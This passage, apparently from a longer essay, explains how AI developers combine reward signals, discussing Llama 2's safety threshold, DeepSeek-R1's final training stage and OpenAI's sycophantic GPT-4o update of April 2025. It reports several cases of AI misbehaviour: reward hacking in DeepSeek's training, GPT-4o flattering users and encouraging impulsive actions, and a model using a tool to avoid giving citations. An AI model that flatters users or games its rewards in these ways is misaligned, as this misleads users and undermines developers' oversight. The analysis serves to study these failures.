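A difference of 0.02 in safety changes the reward by 4 points. The rule also ranks the first response above the third, although the first fails the safety check and the third passes it. This happens because the rule compares the first response's safety score with the third's helpfulness score, and a safety score of 0.14 is not necessarily worse than a helpfulness score of 0.10.

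The same flaw would matter if a team used the rule for truthfulness. Suppose the team divides the earlier Suez scores by 4 and sets a truthfulness threshold of 0.3. Answer A, with the wrong date, fails the check, so its reward is its truthfulness score, 0.25. "I don't know" passes, so its reward is its helpfulness score, also 0.25. A safer version would give every response that fails the check a lower reward than any response that passes.

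Meta tested the 0.15 threshold on its safety data. Of the responses that scored below it, 89% were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of unsafe responses. The other 45% would have received their full helpfulness score on an untagged prompt. A higher threshold would catch more of them but also penalise more safe responses.

Meta's passage reports no experiment comparing this rule with a weighted sum, so the rule's advantage is unproven. However, the rule applies to each response, whereas Safe RLHF limits the average cost across responses.

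Meta ran five rounds of RLHF, using only rejection sampling at first and adding PPO in the later rounds. It initially trained each version only on samples from the one before it, and the third version got worse at writing rhyming poems, a skill that had no reward of its own. Meta reports that including the best samples from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

Meta acknowledged that its own reward models might favour Llama 2, so it had GPT-4 compare the latest version with ChatGPT. Llama 2 still won more than 60% of the time, but by a smaller margin than Meta's reward models gave it. Human raters compared the two systems on a different set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts. They preferred the largest Llama 2 model in 36% of comparisons and called 31.5% ties, so the two systems were about equal.

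### DeepSeek-R1's final training stage

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. DeepSeek trained it in several stages. The last was reinforcement learning on maths, code and logic problems together with general requests, using GRPO and the following rewards:

| Reward | Where it applied | How DeepSeek obtained it |
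|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | maths, code and logic | rules and tests that check the answer |
| Format | all prompts | rules that check the layout |
| Helpfulness | general prompts in the helpfulness set | reward model that sees only the final answer |
| Harmlessness | general prompts in the safety set | reward model that sees the reasoning and the final answer |
| Language consistency | all prompts | share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language |

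DeepSeek writes the total reward as a sum over a batch of prompts, but each general prompt belongs to either the helpfulness set or the safety set and gets only that reward, so training never trades one against the other within a single response. The balance depends mainly on how many prompts of each kind DeepSeek included, and Anthropic corrected its over-cautious policies by adjusting the same proportion. Because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of responses to the same prompt, multiplying all the safety scores by ten would change little.

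This arrangement is simple and avoids having to put two reward models on a common scale. But it doesn't teach the policy what to do when one request calls for both qualities. For example, if a team scored factual questions only for accuracy and all other requests only for helpfulness, training would never penalise an invented fact in a travel plan or a cover letter unless the helpfulness model gave the response a lower score because of it.

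DeepSeek judged helpfulness on the final answer alone to avoid interfering with the reasoning. It judged harmlessness on the whole response, including the reasoning, because harmful content can appear anywhere. Judging helpfulness only on the answer also means that the helpfulness reward doesn't discourage long reasoning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the finished model still overthinks simple questions. A team that cares about verbosity therefore has to decide whether it means the length of the final answer or of everything the model generates, including the reasoning.

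To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times in randomised order, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also made sure the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths across the 66,000 pairs, which reduces length bias, but only on average. It trained the safety model on 106,000 responses labeled safe or unsafe.

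In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell, which Guo and colleagues call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. It didn't use trained reward models for maths, code or logic, because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning.

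In an experiment on a smaller 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the reasoning in one language and left maths scores about the same, but slightly lowered coding scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding scores because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

The next table compares the model before and after the final stage.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
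| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| SimpleQA, correct answers | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Chinese SimpleQA, correct answers | 66.9% | 63.7% |

The biggest gains were on the two tests that measure a judge's preference. Some of the Arena-Hard gain may be an artefact, because DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the helpfulness data using Arena-Hard's prompt format, which in effect trained the policy on a similar judge's preferences. Human votes on Chatbot Arena are more independent evidence. R1 shared first place there in January 2025 in the ranking that adjusts for length and formatting, although that doesn't isolate the final stage's contribution.

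Factual accuracy rose on the English questions and fell on the Chinese ones. The fall could mean more errors or more abstentions. The English gain only brought R1 back to the level of R1-Zero, an earlier model that scored 30.3% and that DeepSeek trained only with rule-based rewards.

Scoring the reasoning for harmlessness didn't make it as safe as the final answer. Without DeepSeek's external filter, R1 averaged 85.9% on six safety benchmarks when testers saw the reasoning and 89.7% when they didn't. Almost all the gap came from HarmBench, where the scores were 35.0% and 58.0%. Guo and colleagues say the HarmBench scores were low because the model failed to refuse requests for copyrighted material, such as song lyrics.

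### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour) and liked by users. The signals and their relative weights shape the finished model.

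The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably added to the shift because they can favour agreeable responses.

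Adding a new reward can lead training to favour agreeing with mistaken users, even if nobody changes the old reward. As an invented example, suppose that the primary reward scores agreement 1 point lower than correction, but user ratings score it 2 points higher. With a weight of 0.4 on user ratings, agreement scores $-1 + 0.4 \times 2 = -0.2$ relative to correction, so training still favours correction. With a weight of 0.6, it scores $+0.2$, and training favours agreement.

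Rescaling can also weaken an existing reward. If a team adds a second, uncorrelated reward with the same spread and weight, dividing by the standard deviation of the total reduces the first reward's effect on the update by 29%, since $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. OpenAI's post-mortem omits the algorithm, what the primary signal measured and all of the weights, so outsiders can't tell whether either calculation resembles what happened.

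OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release, and most of the results looked good. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process.

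The A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users, were positive too. But they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward came from the same kind of ratings. The errors in the reward and the test were therefore correlated, as described in the previous section, so a policy that had learned to please users at the expense of accuracy would be expected to pass.

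The best warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they were more concerned about tone and style, and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. Long-term satisfaction should be a better signal because users may later discover that flattering advice was bad, but it can't replace a check on accuracy.

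In the longer post-mortem, OpenAI announced these changes to its release process:

- It would add sycophancy tests to the process.
- Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a release, even if the evidence came from rough measures or testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.
- Expert testers' hands-on checks would count for more in the final decision.
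- Some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- Announcements of even small updates would list known limitations.

The second change matters most for truthfulness. Until then, OpenAI had mostly used its hallucination and deception evaluations to track overall progress, so a model could get worse on them and still be released. Under the new policy, they work more like a minimum standard than one factor to weigh against others, though OpenAI didn't publish a number for it.

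### From GPT-5 to the 2026 system cards

OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. According to the GPT-5 system card, as quoted in *GPT-5s are alive*, OpenAI scored responses to conversations resembling real use for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. OpenAI was separately scoring a problem that a general reward had failed to prevent. The quoted passage doesn't disclose the reward's weight or whether people or a model assigned the scores.

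OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* also claims significant advances in reducing hallucinations. This doesn't show how OpenAI reduced them, because a factuality reward, better use of search or more frequent abstention could each have that effect.

OpenAI has been more specific about testing. *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*, a supplement to the GPT-5 system card, reports both accuracy and the hallucination rate on SimpleQA. If both are shares of all the questions, the remainder is roughly the abstention rate, which can't be worked out from R1's single count of correct answers. But a developer can measure a quality without rewarding it in training.

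The deception tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card serve mainly to catch regressions before release. They cover behaviours that OpenAI had already found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, such as using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, updated in April 2026, reports results from offline evaluations unless it states otherwise. These evaluations are useful for comparing versions, but the GPT-4o update also did well on the offline evaluations used at the time.

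Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions, and Google DeepMind described Gemini 3 as less sycophantic than earlier versions. These are the companies' own measurements, and they don't identify the training method either.

Published rules for model behaviour give some idea of how developers rank honesty. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", which puts honesty above tact. This ranking doesn't show how many useful answers Anthropic would give up to avoid one error, or whether training enforces it with a weight, a minimum or some other method.

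The GPT-4o episode shows that a model's reward can't be reliably inferred from such a rule. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, yet OpenAI trained and released a sycophantic model because its rewards and tests didn't enforce the rule well enough. InstructGPT's training priorities also differed from those in its final evaluations. To check whether a developer's training matches its stated priorities, outsiders would need to know what each reward measures, how the developer combines the rewards, and how often the finished model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines to answer.
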